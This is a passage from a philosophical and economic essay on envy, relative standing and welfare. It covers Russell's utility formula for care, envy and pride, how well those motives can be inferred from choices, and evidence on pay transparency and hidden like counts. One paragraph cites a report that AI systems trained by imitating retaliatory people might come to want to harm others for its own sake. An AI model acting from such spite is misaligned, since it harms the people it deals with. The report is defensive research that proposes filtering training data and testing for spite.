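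Morgan-Knapp (2019) argues in *Comparative Pride* that doing better than others adds nothing to the value of doing well. Much of this argument about pride also applies to Alice's pots.

People can still learn from comparison how good their work is. Morgan-Knapp describes a young violinist who applies to a summer camp and learns that the judges found her phrasing the most nuanced among hundreds of applicants. She may never have thought about her phrasing before. Now she knows it is good, and she can be proud of it without being proud that the others played less well.

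Morgan-Knapp's main example is Claire Tuggle, who in 2015 swam the 200-yard freestyle in 1:58.20, a US record for girls aged ten and under. Suppose she had been born early and had turned eleven a few days before she swam exactly the same race. She would not have set a record, or even come in the top 100 for her new age group that year. It seems absurd that the same swim would have been a lesser achievement.

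Someone might object that age limits are arbitrary and that beating other good swimmers of about Claire's age still adds something. Morgan-Knapp answers by asking why the others were slower. Some were physically incapable of swimming that fast, some had no pool or good coach, some didn't try hard enough, and some were unlucky. He can't see how beating someone who was slower for any of these reasons makes Claire's swim more valuable. He adds that it is incoherent to value both good swimming and other people's failure to swim well.

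Morgan-Knapp also says that Claire isn't responsible for how slowly others swim. That is a good reason for her not to be proud of it, but something can be good for a person without her being responsible for it, as a sunny day is. The example of her birthday doesn't depend on responsibility, so it is more useful when we apply the argument to welfare.

D'Arms and Jacobson could reply that "fast" means nothing until we know how fast people swim. This is true of the word, but welfare doesn't have to depend on whether we call a time fast. If each second off her time makes Claire's achievement a little greater, we don't need to decide at what point it becomes excellent. Her achievement could then keep its worth even if other swimmers improved so much that we stopped calling her time fast.

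It also matters whether we compare Claire with what others do or with what they could do. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Morgan-Knapp quotes, thought that we can judge how well someone does something only by how others do it or can do it. If the standard is what people can do, a faster swimmer shows that people were always capable of swimming faster than we thought, but doesn't make Claire's swim worse. Claire's rank is then, as Morgan-Knapp says, only evidence of how well she swam.

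If we judge Alice by what others actually do, we also have to decide which others. She was excellent among the town's 40 potters but might never have been excellent in the country as a whole. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that there are various comparison classes. But if nothing makes the town the right comparison class, it is hard to say whether she lost anything when Bob overtook her.

Fletcher suggests testing whether something belongs on the list by imagining two people who differ only in whether they have it. Suppose two potters in different towns make equally good pots with equal effort, have equally close friends and enjoy their days equally. One is the best in her town, while the other is twelfth because her town has more good potters. If neither knows her rank, it is hard to believe that the first has a better life. Someone who does believe it may be thinking of the sales and admiration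 that usually come with being first, and Fletcher warns that such practical advantages can mislead us.

This is only an intuition, and Protasi thinks the dispute comes down to conflicting intuitions about value and its relation to human psychology. Evolution doesn't settle the dispute either. D'Arms and Jacobson treat our deep concern with rank as a reason to think that rank matters, while Morgan-Knapp thinks our ancestors' need to compete would have produced this concern whether or not rank matters. *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (Berker 2025) challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that any account of when emotions such as fear and pride are fitting must depend on human responses. If there is an account for envy that doesn't, the fact that nearly everyone cares about rank is weaker evidence that rank is good for us.

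The case for counting rank is better when a person values being first for its own sake. *Priority and Position* recounts that the singer Maria Callas insisted on earning one dollar more than the next-highest-paid singer at any opera house where she performed. If standing is good in itself, her life would be worse if another singer earned a dollar more than she did, even if her own pay and singing stayed the same. None of the three lists includes standing, so counting her loss would require adding standing to the list or arguing that it is part of achievement.

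### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose we do add standing to the list. Alice makes pots because she enjoys it and has no interest in how they compare with anyone else's. When Bob overtakes her, the account implies that her life has become worse, although she wouldn't care if she found out he had.

This is an example of a general objection to objective lists. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Fletcher quotes, thought it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that something could be good for a person without engaging her at all. Fletcher agrees that some lists have this fault. If the only good on a list were filling a certain social role, a person who filled that role but hated it would still count as doing well.

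Fletcher replies that every good on his list already involves the person's attitudes. Alice can't be Bob's friend without some affection for him, and she can't achieve something without aiming at it. But these goods aren't good because she wants them. On Fletcher's list, an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul still benefits from any pleasure he does feel, and hedonists have to say the same.

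If an objective-list theorist answers Railton this way, they have a reason to leave relative standing off the list, because a person can rank first or fifth without having any attitude to their rank. Knowledge might fail the same test, since someone can know a great deal of chemistry and find all of it boring.

Fletcher's reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose Alice qualifies as an accountant to please her father. She aims to pass the exams and does, but she feels nothing when she passes and never wants to work as an accountant. Passing still counts as an achievement on Fletcher's list.

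Hybrid accounts avoid this by requiring both a worthwhile object and the person's engagement with it. Shelly Kagan explored such a view in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009). On this view, Alice benefits from her accountancy exams only if she cares about them. She wouldn't benefit from counting grains of sand, even if she loved it, because it isn't worthwhile.

On a hybrid account, Alice loses from a fall in rank only if rank is worthwhile and she cares about hers. If Morgan-Knapp is right that rank adds no value, her fall isn't a loss even if she cares about her rank, although the distress it causes might be one.

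A hybrid account also explains a kind of harm that the simpler list can miss. Suppose Alice loved her garden until Bob paid someone to landscape his, and now she sees only what hers lacks. Her garden is as beautiful as before and she works in it as skilfully, but she no longer enjoys it. If half of the garden's value to her depended on her enjoying it, she has lost that half. A list that includes pleasure would count the lost enjoyment like any other lost pleasure. On a hybrid account, the loss is worse than losing interest in a status symbol, because the garden was worth enjoying.

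A hybrid account, however, brings back the problem of people who have adapted to having little. Suppose Dana grew up among people who thought education was pointless for someone like her, and she has never been able to take any interest in it. A simple list that includes knowledge implies that she is missing something good. On a hybrid account, more knowledge would do her no good unless her attitude changed, so we could say only that she would be better off if she came to enjoy learning.

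### How much friendship makes up for lost standing?

An objective-list account with several goods also needs to say how they add up. Suppose Alice could move to a town where hardly anyone makes pots. She would be the best potter there but would rarely see her friends. Suppose that the move would raise her standing by 4 units and her pleasure by 1, and reduce her friendship by 2. If a unit of friendship counts w times as much as a unit of either of the others, her welfare changes by

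4 + 1 − 2w

If all the goods count equally, she gains 3 by moving. If friendship counts 2.5 times as much as each of the others, the move leaves her no better or worse off, and if it counts three times as much, she loses 1. If standing isn't on the list, the change is 1 − 2w, where w is friendship's weight relative to pleasure, so moving makes her worse off whenever friendship counts more than half as much as pleasure.

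Fletcher takes no position on how to weigh the goods. He points out that they might all count equally, or some might be necessary for a good life however much a person has of the others. If close friendship is necessary and the move would leave Alice without it, no amount of standing could give her a good life in the new town.

Friendship also has no natural unit, and the lists don't provide one. Alice could set the weight of each good herself, but then how well her life goes would depend partly on her own attitudes, and she might give standing a high weight because she envies Bob. If officials set the weights, they could end up telling her that she is better off without her friends. Fletcher notes that a list doesn't by itself permit anyone to force its goods on people, but an official who uses it to compare policies still has to choose weights.

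Without weights, we can often show on this account that Alice has lost something, but not how much. We couldn't use it to set Layard's corrective tax, which requires her loss and Bob's gain in the same units. Some choices don't require weights, though. If Bob starts coming to Alice's kitchen on Fridays and stops suggesting restaurants, they get their friendship back and neither gives up anything else on the list.

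## Inferring envy and care from what people do

Harsanyi would leave Alice's envy out of the social total, but that requires knowing how much of what she wants comes from envy. An AI system would have to infer this mostly from what she does.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn by observing people. Such a machine would find that people quite often want others to have less. Russell attributes most of this to envy, resentment and pride, by which he means the pleasure of being ahead, rather than to sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his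 wife and all his children. One second-hand remark can't show how common such feelings are, but a machine that learned from everyone would have to deal with them.

### Russell's formula

Russell divides what Alice wants into two parts. Her intrinsic wellbeing, w_A, covers things such as shelter, warmth and safety, which are good for her whatever happens to other people. Her other preferences are about Bob's intrinsic wellbeing, w_B. Her overall utility is

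U_A = w_A + C·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

C is how much Alice cares about Bob, E is how much she envies him, and P is how much pride she takes in being ahead of him. Suppose w_A is 10 and w_B is 15, and Alice has C = 0.5, E = 0.2 and no pride. Her utility is 10 + 7.5 − 1, or 16.5. If Bob's wellbeing then rises to 20, hers becomes 10 + 10 − 2, or 18. Envy now lowers her utility by 2 instead of 1, but she is still better off overall because her care for Bob adds 10 instead of 7.5.

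Collecting the terms gives

U_A = (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C − E − P)·w_B

Envy and pride both increase the weight on Alice's own wellbeing and reduce the weight on Bob's. If E + P is greater than C, the weight on Bob's wellbeing is negative, and Alice would give up something of her own to make him worse off. This is why Russell says envy and pride work mathematically in roughly the same way as sadism.

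### Two Alices who make the same choices

Doubling both weights in the formula would not change which outcome Alice prefers. Her choices therefore reveal only the ratio between them,

k = (C − E − P)/(1 + E + P)

Russell points out that it is hard to tell an Alice who cares a lot but is also envious from one who cares only a little and has no envy. In this example, it is impossible:

| | Envious Alice | Unenvious Alice |
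|---|---|---|
| Care, C | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Envy, E | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pride, P | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on her own wellbeing | 1.2 | 1 |
| Weight on Bob's wellbeing | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Ratio, k | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose each Alice can give up 10 units of wellbeing so that Bob gains 30. Both refuse, because with k = 0.25 Bob's gain is worth only 7.5 units of their own. If a machine sets envy to zero, it treats the envious Alice as caring twice as much about Bob as the unenvious one. Bob's gain is then worth 15 units to her, so the machine would accept the offer she refused. It would still refuse on behalf of the unenvious Alice.

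But the machine doesn't know which Alice it has observed. From k = 0.25 it can conclude only that

C = 0.25 + 1.25·(E + P)

Each extra 0.1 of envy or pride that it assumes raises its estimate of her care by 0.125. If it assumes E + P is 0.6, it will conclude that she cares about Bob as much as about herself. Watching her make a thousand more choices of the same kind would give a more precise value of k, but its estimate of her care would still depend on the value it assumes for E + P.

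### Choices from ahead and from behind

The problem arises partly because Russell's formula treats a gap the same way whoever is ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed a model that separates the two cases. If Alice receives x_A and Bob receives x_B, her utility is

U_A = x_A − α·max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β·max(x_A − x_B, 0)

As *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) explains, α measures how much she dislikes having less than Bob, and β how much she dislikes having more. Economists often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that both are positive and that α is at least as large as β. The model also covers simple altruism. If β is 0.2 and α is −0.2, her utility is 0.8·x_A + 0.2·x_B, so her ratio is 0.25 whether she is ahead or behind.

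We can combine this with Russell's formula by letting Alice envy Bob only when she is behind. When she is ahead, only care affects how she treats him, so her ratio is C. When she is behind, it is (C − E)/(1 + E). The envious Alice now has a ratio of 0.5 when ahead and 0.25 when behind, while the unenvious Alice has 0.25 in both positions. A machine could tell the two Alices apart if it observed enough choices from each position.

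If Alice may also be proud when she is ahead, the machine again has too little information. It has two ratios from which to estimate three quantities, and very different people can produce the same two ratios:

| | Care | Envy when behind | Pride when ahead | Ratio when ahead | Ratio when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Envious and proud | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
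| Uncomfortable being ahead | 0.25 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last person is more generous when she is ahead because she dislikes having more than Bob, which counts as negative pride. She feels no envy, but a machine programmed to rule out negative pride would wrongly classify her as envious.

Russell mentions in a note that people usually envy visible things such as status and possessions, not wellbeing itself. This suggests another test. Suppose Alice can give up free time, which nobody would notice, either to get Bob treatment for his bad back or to help him buy a boat. If she envies only what she can see, how much she would give up for the treatment depends only on C, while how much she would give up for the boat depends on C − E − P. The envious Alice would give up to 0.5 units of her wellbeing for each unit Bob gains from the treatment, but 0.3 for each unit he gains from the boat.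 The unenvious Alice would give up to 0.25 for either. The test works even if Alice is proud, but it fails if she also envies Bob's good health.

### What researchers can recover from choices

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) tried to measure care, envy and guilt together in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. Their 73 participants repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, with every payment drawn at random from 1 to 5. In the more common experiment, a person divides a fixed sum. If she has more than the other player, each unit she gives away also narrows the gap, so her generosity looks the same as discomfort at being ahead.

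The researchers compared 526 formulas. The formula that best fitted the choices had separate terms for a person's own payment, the other player's payment, being behind and being ahead. On average, participants put a weight of 0.68 on their own payment and 0.05 on the other player's. Their average dislike of being behind was 0.02, and their average dislike of being ahead was 0.26. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed the opposite order.

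Participants also predicted other people's choices, and their initial predictions implied an average envy of 0.20, far more than their own choices showed. If people make the same mistake outside the laboratory, a machine that relied on their opinions of one another would overestimate envy. However, the participants knew they might meet the same player again, which could have made them more generous. They were also choosing between small payments, so the low envy in their own choices may not apply to people like Alice, who sees Bob's boat every morning.

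To check how well the method works for individuals, the researchers simulated people with known motives, each making 60 choices. The correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.86 for care, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt. The estimates therefore accounted for only about half of the variation in envy, even though the simulated people followed exactly the formula that the researchers used to estimate their motives. A different formula fitted 37 of the 73 real participants better.

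If all the effects in the formula were proportional, the method would face the same problem as Russell's machine. Adding 0.1 to both care and envy, and subtracting 0.1 from both self-interest and guilt, would leave every choice unchanged. Stanley and colleagues avoid this exact equivalence by letting the effects of payments and gaps grow at different rates as the amounts increase. But the simulations recovered the rate for gaps poorly, with a correlation of 0.37. Participants with higher estimates of care also tended to have higher estimates of envy. Caring people may really be more envious, but errors in separating the two motives would produce the same pattern.

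The machine also has to learn what is good for Alice and Bob, which Russell's formula takes as given. If Alice moves to Bob's town, she may like the town or want to be near him. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that observing the same individual in different groups can separate her own goals from her concern for others, if the groups differ enough. They tested their method on simulated games, including one in which antisocial chefs have to cook together. When other methods had confused the two, trying to make the simulated individuals more altruistic could produce hostile behaviour, so editing preferences that a machine has learned can be risky.

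Their model gives each person a single weight for the welfare of others, so it would assign 0.25 to both the envious and the unenvious Alice. It also assumes that this weight doesn't depend on whom she is with, which would be a bad assumption for envy, since people tend to envy their competitors.

People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what suits them. Alice might help Bob buy his boat and only then discover how much she minds seeing it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual methods for inferring preferences assume people already choose nearly as well as they can. It proves that a machine can sometimes learn the preferences of someone who is still learning, but that in other cases this can't be guaranteed.

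A choice can also look envious when it has another motive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose Bob offers Alice 2 out of 10 and she refuses. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting would give her a utility of 2 − 6α and refusing gives her 0, so the machine would infer that α is greater than a third. But she may have refused because she thinks everyone should reject such offers, and then the machine would be wrong to attribute her refusal to envy. *Social preferences or moral concerns* includes this kind of moral reasoning in its model alongside envy.

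Alice's choices also depend on what she expects from Bob. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) finds that players' beliefs about each other's envy and guilt can support more than one outcome. So if Alice refuses to cooperate with Bob, she may distrust him rather than envy him.

### What happens if the machine sets envy to zero

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a 2019 talk, Russell suggested giving zero weight to preferences based on sadism, pride and envy. In his book he is more hesitant about pride and envy. Besides the difficulty of separating them from care, he worries that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others.

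An example shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose a machine divides 100 units between Alice and Bob to maximise the sum of their utilities. Each person's intrinsic wellbeing is the logarithm of what they receive, and Bob cares only about himself.

| What the machine counts besides intrinsic wellbeing | Envious Alice receives | Unenvious Alice receives |
|---|---|---|
| Care and envy | 48 | 44 |
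| Care only | 40 | 44 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |

When envy is set to zero, the envious Alice loses 8 units. She ends up with less than the unenvious Alice because she cares more about Bob, even though both would make the same choices themselves.

Russell recognises that it can seem unfair for the nicer person to get less, but replies that, in his simple model, she would resist any transfer to herself. I think this is a mistake. Once the machine has maximised the total, moving a tiny amount from Bob to Alice leaves that total unchanged. Bob loses because he is selfish, so Alice must gain. She would therefore like more than 40, even though she cares about him.

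The last row follows Dworkin's rule of ignoring everything people want for others. A machine that used this rule to divide things among people wouldn't need to distinguish care from envy, since it would count neither. It would still have to learn what is good for each person. The rule would be much less suitable for a machine that helps Alice with her own decisions. If she asked it to help her write a will, ignoring how much she cares about her child would be absurd.

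Russell's worry about self-esteem might have a similar solution. The machine could count Alice's self-respect as part of her intrinsic wellbeing and ignore only her wish to be ahead of Bob, which would let it protect her self-respect without keeping Bob behind her. But the machine would need to know whether she is proud of her pots because they are good or because they are better than his, and her choices may look the same in either case.

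Setting E to zero would remove Alice's distress at Bob's being ahead as well as her hostile wish, because Russell's description of the term includes both. To disregard the wish but still count the distress, a machine would have to estimate the two separately. It would also need to account for envy when anticipating her reactions, or it would wrongly predict that she would be pleased when it helped Bob buy a bigger boat.

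Russell stresses that a machine that learns about people's envy needn't become envious itself. That is true of the machines he proposes, which treat Alice's preferences as facts about her. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* considers systems trained in other ways. One that learned by imitating people who often retaliate, even when retaliating doesn't benefit them, might come to want to harm others as an end in itself. The report suggests filtering the training examples and telling the people who provide them what to demonstrate. It adds that developers would need good tests for spite, because we may sometimes want an AI to punish uncooperative behaviour.

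### When everyone wants to be ahead

Some AI safety writers have raised a different problem. Even an AI that knew exactly what everyone wanted couldn't satisfy everyone who wanted to be ahead of everyone else. It might be able to give all 40 potters in Alice's town a better kiln, but only one of them can be the best potter.

One reply is that people can care about different rankings. Alice could be the best potter, Bob the best sailor and Dana the best singer. But people may not be able to choose which rankings they care about, and being first might feel less special if there were thousands of rankings.

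Another reply is that people want status only for what it brings, such as friends or attention, and an AI could give them those things directly. This is probably true of many people, but some keep pursuing status after they have everything it could bring them. If the AI changed what they wanted, it would no longer be satisfying their preferences. It could instead make everyone feel superior, but most of them would be mistaken, and someone who wants to be the best potter doesn't just want to believe that she is.

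The AI can still choose between outcomes without satisfying everyone, by adding up people's utilities. In Russell's formula, if Alice and Bob have the same total of envy and pride, one gains from a change in the gap between them exactly what the other loses. Their comparisons cancel in the sum, so the AI makes the same choice as if it had ignored them. If Alice is more envious or proud than Bob, counting the comparisons gives her a larger share just for being more competitive. This seems a good reason to leave comparisons out when dividing things between people.

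The problem is also smaller if people mainly dislike being behind. Not everyone can be ahead, but nobody is behind if everyone has the same. Neither the online points experiment nor Stanley and colleagues' study found that people generally enjoy being ahead. An AI could satisfy people who dislike gaps by narrowing those gaps, but it couldn't satisfy two singers who each insisted, like Maria Callas, on earning a dollar more than the other.

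## Reducing distress by controlling what people see of others

An AI can't make all 40 potters in Alice's town the best, but it might be able to hide from her that Bob's pots are better than hers. Felt comparison hurts her only if she knows about his gain, so hiding the gain would prevent that loss. Hiding others' gains does little about the other ways she can lose. For example, if the clinic takes bookings only online, she needs a smartphone whether or not she ever sees her neighbours using theirs.

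Employers, governments and technology companies already control much of what people see of each other's lives, and an AI assistant that summarises someone's messages could do the same.

| Means | What Alice no longer sees | What she can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pay or tax records | What Bob earns | His car, house and holidays |
| Hidden like counts | How many people liked Bob's photographs | The photographs |
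| Ranking enviable posts lower | Most of the photographs | Any that she looks for or that friends send her |
| Showing her different people | Bob's posts | Posts by people whose lives are more like hers |
| An assistant that leaves out his success | His promotion, when she asks for the day's news | Whatever she hears elsewhere |

The best evidence is about pay, because researchers have been able to compare people who could easily see others' incomes with people who couldn't.

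### Showing people what others earn

Income tax records are public in Norway, and in 2001 they became easy to search online. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29% afterwards, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

If richer people were 1 point happier than poorer people before 2001, they were 1.29 points happier afterwards. Poorer people might have lost 0.29 points, richer people might have gained 0.29, or the change might have been split between them. Average happiness in a country changes for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which happened. This matters to anyone who wants to hide the records again, because if the rich gained as much as the poor lost, hiding them would mainly transfer happiness from the rich to the poor.

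A randomised experiment at the University of California shows more clearly who gets hurt. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the pay of California's state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) emailed a random selection of staff at three campuses about the site, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. Most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

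The main sample had 6,411 people. Among people earning less than the median for their department and job type, the email lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation and raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The effects were largest in the lowest-paid quarter of each department. People above the median were no more satisfied after the email, which fits the online points experiment, where nobody seemed to enjoy being ahead.

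These figures compare everyone who got the email with everyone who didn't, although about half the recipients never looked at the site. If the email affected only the extra 28% who visited because of it, the effect on them was about 3.6 times as large (1/0.28), or over a third of a standard deviation. Card and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for staff in general, since people who care most about relative pay were probably the most likely to look.

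Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and people who had received the email were slightly less likely to answer. The response rate fell by a similar amount in another group, who got an email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. The nuisance of an extra email therefore probably caused the drop, not what people had learned about their colleagues.

The satisfaction score combined three questions, one of which was whether the person thought their wage was fair compared with others in the department. Part of the fall in satisfaction may therefore reflect a correct judgement by some staff that the university was underpaying them. Looking for a new job could also be a sensible response. Secrecy would have spared the low-paid staff some distress, but it would also have denied them information they could act on.

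### Peers' pay and managers' pay

It also matters whose pay people see. In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022) studied 2,060 employees of a large bank in Southeast Asia. They asked them to guess the average pay of their peers and of their managers, then gave a random selection of them accurate figures. They used the bank's records to see how the employees worked afterwards.

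| What an employee comes to believe | Hours in the office | Emails sent | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers earn 10% more than she thought | +1.5% | +1.3% | +1.1%, not statistically significant |
| Peers earn 10% more than she thought | −9.4% | −4.3% | −7.3% |

The two estimates for hours are only just statistically significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain. But the effects of peers' and managers' pay differed significantly on all three measures.

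Employees who learned that their managers earned more also expected to earn more themselves in five years. The effect on their work was close to zero when the managers held positions they could not realistically reach. This looks like Hirschman and Rothschild's tunnel effect, in which people welcome others' progress as long as they expect to follow. Learning that peers earned more, however, lowered employees' satisfaction with their pay and their jobs. A bank that hid all salaries would spare employees the news that their peers earn more, but would also deprive them of the news that their managers do.

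Hiding pay doesn't stop people from comparing, because they can still guess. Cullen and Perez-Truglia found that employees' guesses about their peers' average pay were off by 11.5% on average, with no general tendency to guess too high or too low. Suppose Alice earns 40,000 and, because pay is secret, thinks her colleagues earn 46,000 when they earn 42,000. She then feels 4,000 further behind than she is.

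Cullen (2024) notes in the review *Is Pay Transparency Good?* that bank employees worked longer and sold more after learning that their peers earned less than they had expected. The case for hiding pay therefore depends partly on what people wrongly believe when they lack the information. It is strongest where low-paid people assume that everyone earns about the same as they do, because the truth can then only disappoint them.

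### Hidden likes and a week away from Facebook

Hiding like counts is closer to what a feed could do for Alice. Facebook and Instagram introduced Project Daisy in November 2019 to relieve the stress that teenagers often felt about how many likes their posts received. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes a prototype that hid the counts from viewers but let people see the likes on their own posts. In the companies' tests, likes mattered less to teenagers, and some revenue-related measures fell.

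Hiding likes reduced negative social comparison among teenagers, according to the newsletter selfctrl, though this is a brief second-hand summary of Meta's research. Overall measures of their wellbeing apparently didn't change, according to a slide that Facebook employees showed Mark Zuckerberg in 2020. Screenagers, a website about young people and screens, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the slide.

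These results could all be true. Alice might care less about likes and compare herself with Bob a little less without becoming happier overall. She could still see Bob's kitchen, even though the prototype hid how many people admired it.

Instagram then tested hidden likes as an option in 2021. Its head, Adam Mosseri, told users that some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see what was popular (Fortune, 2021). Instagram eventually let people choose. A court filing of October 2023, reposted on HackerNoon in *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement* (metaeatsbrains, 2023), criticises Meta for not making hidden counts the default for young users and accuses the company of misrepresenting that decision.

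In another internal study, Project Mercury (2020), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings, from a lawsuit by US school districts, allege that Meta then ended the research and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

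Meta disputes the allegations and says the study's method was flawed, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. Its internal objection has some merit, because people know whether they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. But Firstpost reports that one employee insisted the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. If Meta was worried about expectations, it could also have run a better study.

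Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show how much people would gain from seeing fewer enviable posts. Someone who leaves Facebook for a week also has more time, reads fewer arguments and may sleep better. She could feel less depressed for those reasons and, as a side effect, compare herself with others less.

To separate the effect of seeing fewer enviable posts from the effect of spending less time online, a researcher could randomly assign people to four groups. One would keep its usual feed and hours, one would see fewer enviable posts, one would spend less time online, and one would do both. Suppose that, compared with the first group, wellbeing rises by 0.02 standard deviations with the filtered feed, 0.06 with less time and 0.07 with both. Filtering then adds 0.02 for people who use the service as usual but only 0.01 for people who have cut down. Attributing the whole 0.07 to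 comparison would overstate the benefit of filtering more than threefold.

Project Daisy comes closer to isolating the effect of comparison, because people could stay on the service. But commercial measures fell, which suggests that people may have used the service differently once the counts were gone, so it isn't a perfect test either.

### Ranking and the wider dispute

The evidence on ranking is weaker still. According to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), Meta's researchers found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw significantly more posts that judged body types, displayed bodies prominently or dealt with disordered eating. The posts might have made them feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad might have looked at such posts for longer, which led the ranking system to show them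 more. In the second case, the system could show Alice more pictures of Bob's house because they bother her.

A service could also change whom she sees. In the penny-matching game described earlier, people seemed to compare themselves with the most similar players they had information about. If people do the same with feeds, replacing a celebrity with a neighbour might make comparison more painful, even though the neighbour is much poorer than the celebrity.

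Researchers also disagree about the effects of social media in general. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) give seven lines of evidence that it isn't reasonably safe for young people. They say in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* that these include improvements in mental health when people use it less. The earlier *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* cited studies from Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere that found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health.

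Court cases have made more of Meta's research public, but much of it isn't about comparison. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* that Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 that the company had restricted a large internal study of young Instagram users' harmful experiences. Such experiences can include many things besides seeing that other people have more, so a good case for protecting teenagers from social media isn't by itself a good case for hiding Bob's house from Alice.

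### Concealed discrimination

A male colleague secretly told Lilly Ledbetter his salary, and she learned that their employer was paying her less than her male colleagues for the same work. Without his message, she would have been spared the discovery but would have stayed underpaid. Cullen describes how Ledbetter used the information to sue, and the case led to a 2009 US law that made it easier to bring claims over unequal pay.

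This creates a problem for a subjective-wellbeing account. Suppose the leaked figures lowered the life satisfaction of the 80 employees whom a firm secretly underpaid by a total of 40 points over a year, and the firm then raised their pay from 35,000 to 40,000. On Layard and De Neve's benchmark, each employee gains 0.3 × ln(40/35), or 0.04 points a year, which makes 3.2 points for all 80. At that rate, the raise would take over twelve years to offset the loss from the leak.

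The result changes if the firm corrects unfair pay quickly. If the employees are upset for only a month, they lose 3.3 points and make it up in just over a year. So even someone who cares only about wellbeing shouldn't judge a disclosure policy by how people feel in the weeks after they learn the truth. If people are miserable for a long time because their employer refuses to pay them fairly, an obvious remedy is for the employer to pay them fairly.

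Employers can also reveal unfair pay without revealing everyone's salary. In Germany, an employee of a firm with more than 200 workers can ask for pay statistics for her occupation, broken down by gender. Alice could learn that women in her job earn 5,000 less than men, but not what Bob earns. This would probably still upset her, but she could use the information.

### Bargaining when everyone can see

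Cullen explains why hiding pay can strengthen workers' bargaining position, even though someone who knows what colleagues earn can ask for the same. If every raise is visible, the employer knows that raising one person's pay will lead others to ask for more, so it has a reason to refuse everyone.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose an hour's work is worth 32 to an employer, but workers know only that it is worth between 0 and 40. Their best alternatives also pay between 0 and 40, and all values in both ranges are equally likely. If pay is secret, each worker does best to ask for a wage halfway between their alternative and 40, so a worker whose alternative pays 12 asks for 26. The employer accepts any demand up to 32, so it hires the 60% of workers whose alternatives pay 24 or less, at wages from 20 to 32 that average 26.

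If pay is public, everyone it hires sees the highest wage and demands it. If the employer sets a limit of w, it hires a share w/40 of the workers and makes 32 − w on each, so its profit per applicant is

w(32 − w)/40

This is highest when w is 16. Everyone hired now earns the same, but they earn 10 less than the previous average, and only 40% of workers take the job.

Real effects are much smaller. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, studied US laws that protect workers' right to discuss their pay and found that wages fell by about 2%. Cullen's review reports that such policies have generally narrowed pay gaps between co-workers while lowering average wages. Blumkin, Lagziel and Margalioth (2022), in *A Case for Pay Secrecy*, argue on theoretical grounds that workers who mind what their peers earn can gain from secrecy.

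If Alice alone learns what Bob earns, she can bargain better, but if everyone in the firm learns what everyone else earns, the average worker may end up with less. Information about pay at other employers doesn't have this drawback. When people can see which firms pay more, they apply to those firms and negotiate better offers, and employers have to compete harder for them. Hiding this information would cost workers a lot and do little to spare them from comparing themselves with their coworkers.

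### Lost hope, and comparison that moves elsewhere

People may also miss good news about what they could achieve. Employees at the bank underestimated their managers' pay by 14.1% on average. Correcting this would raise their guess by about 16%, and on the estimates above they would then work about 2.5% longer. That is good for the bank, but whether it is good for the employees depends on their chances of promotion. If they all work harder for the same few senior jobs, most will be in the same position as the families who paid for tutoring.

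Hope can be worth having even when it comes with envy. Suppose Bob grew up on Alice's street, trained as a nurse at 40 and has just bought his first house. Alice might feel envious when she reads his post, then look up the course the following month. A filter that learns only from her immediate reaction would hide the post and have no data on what she would have done later.

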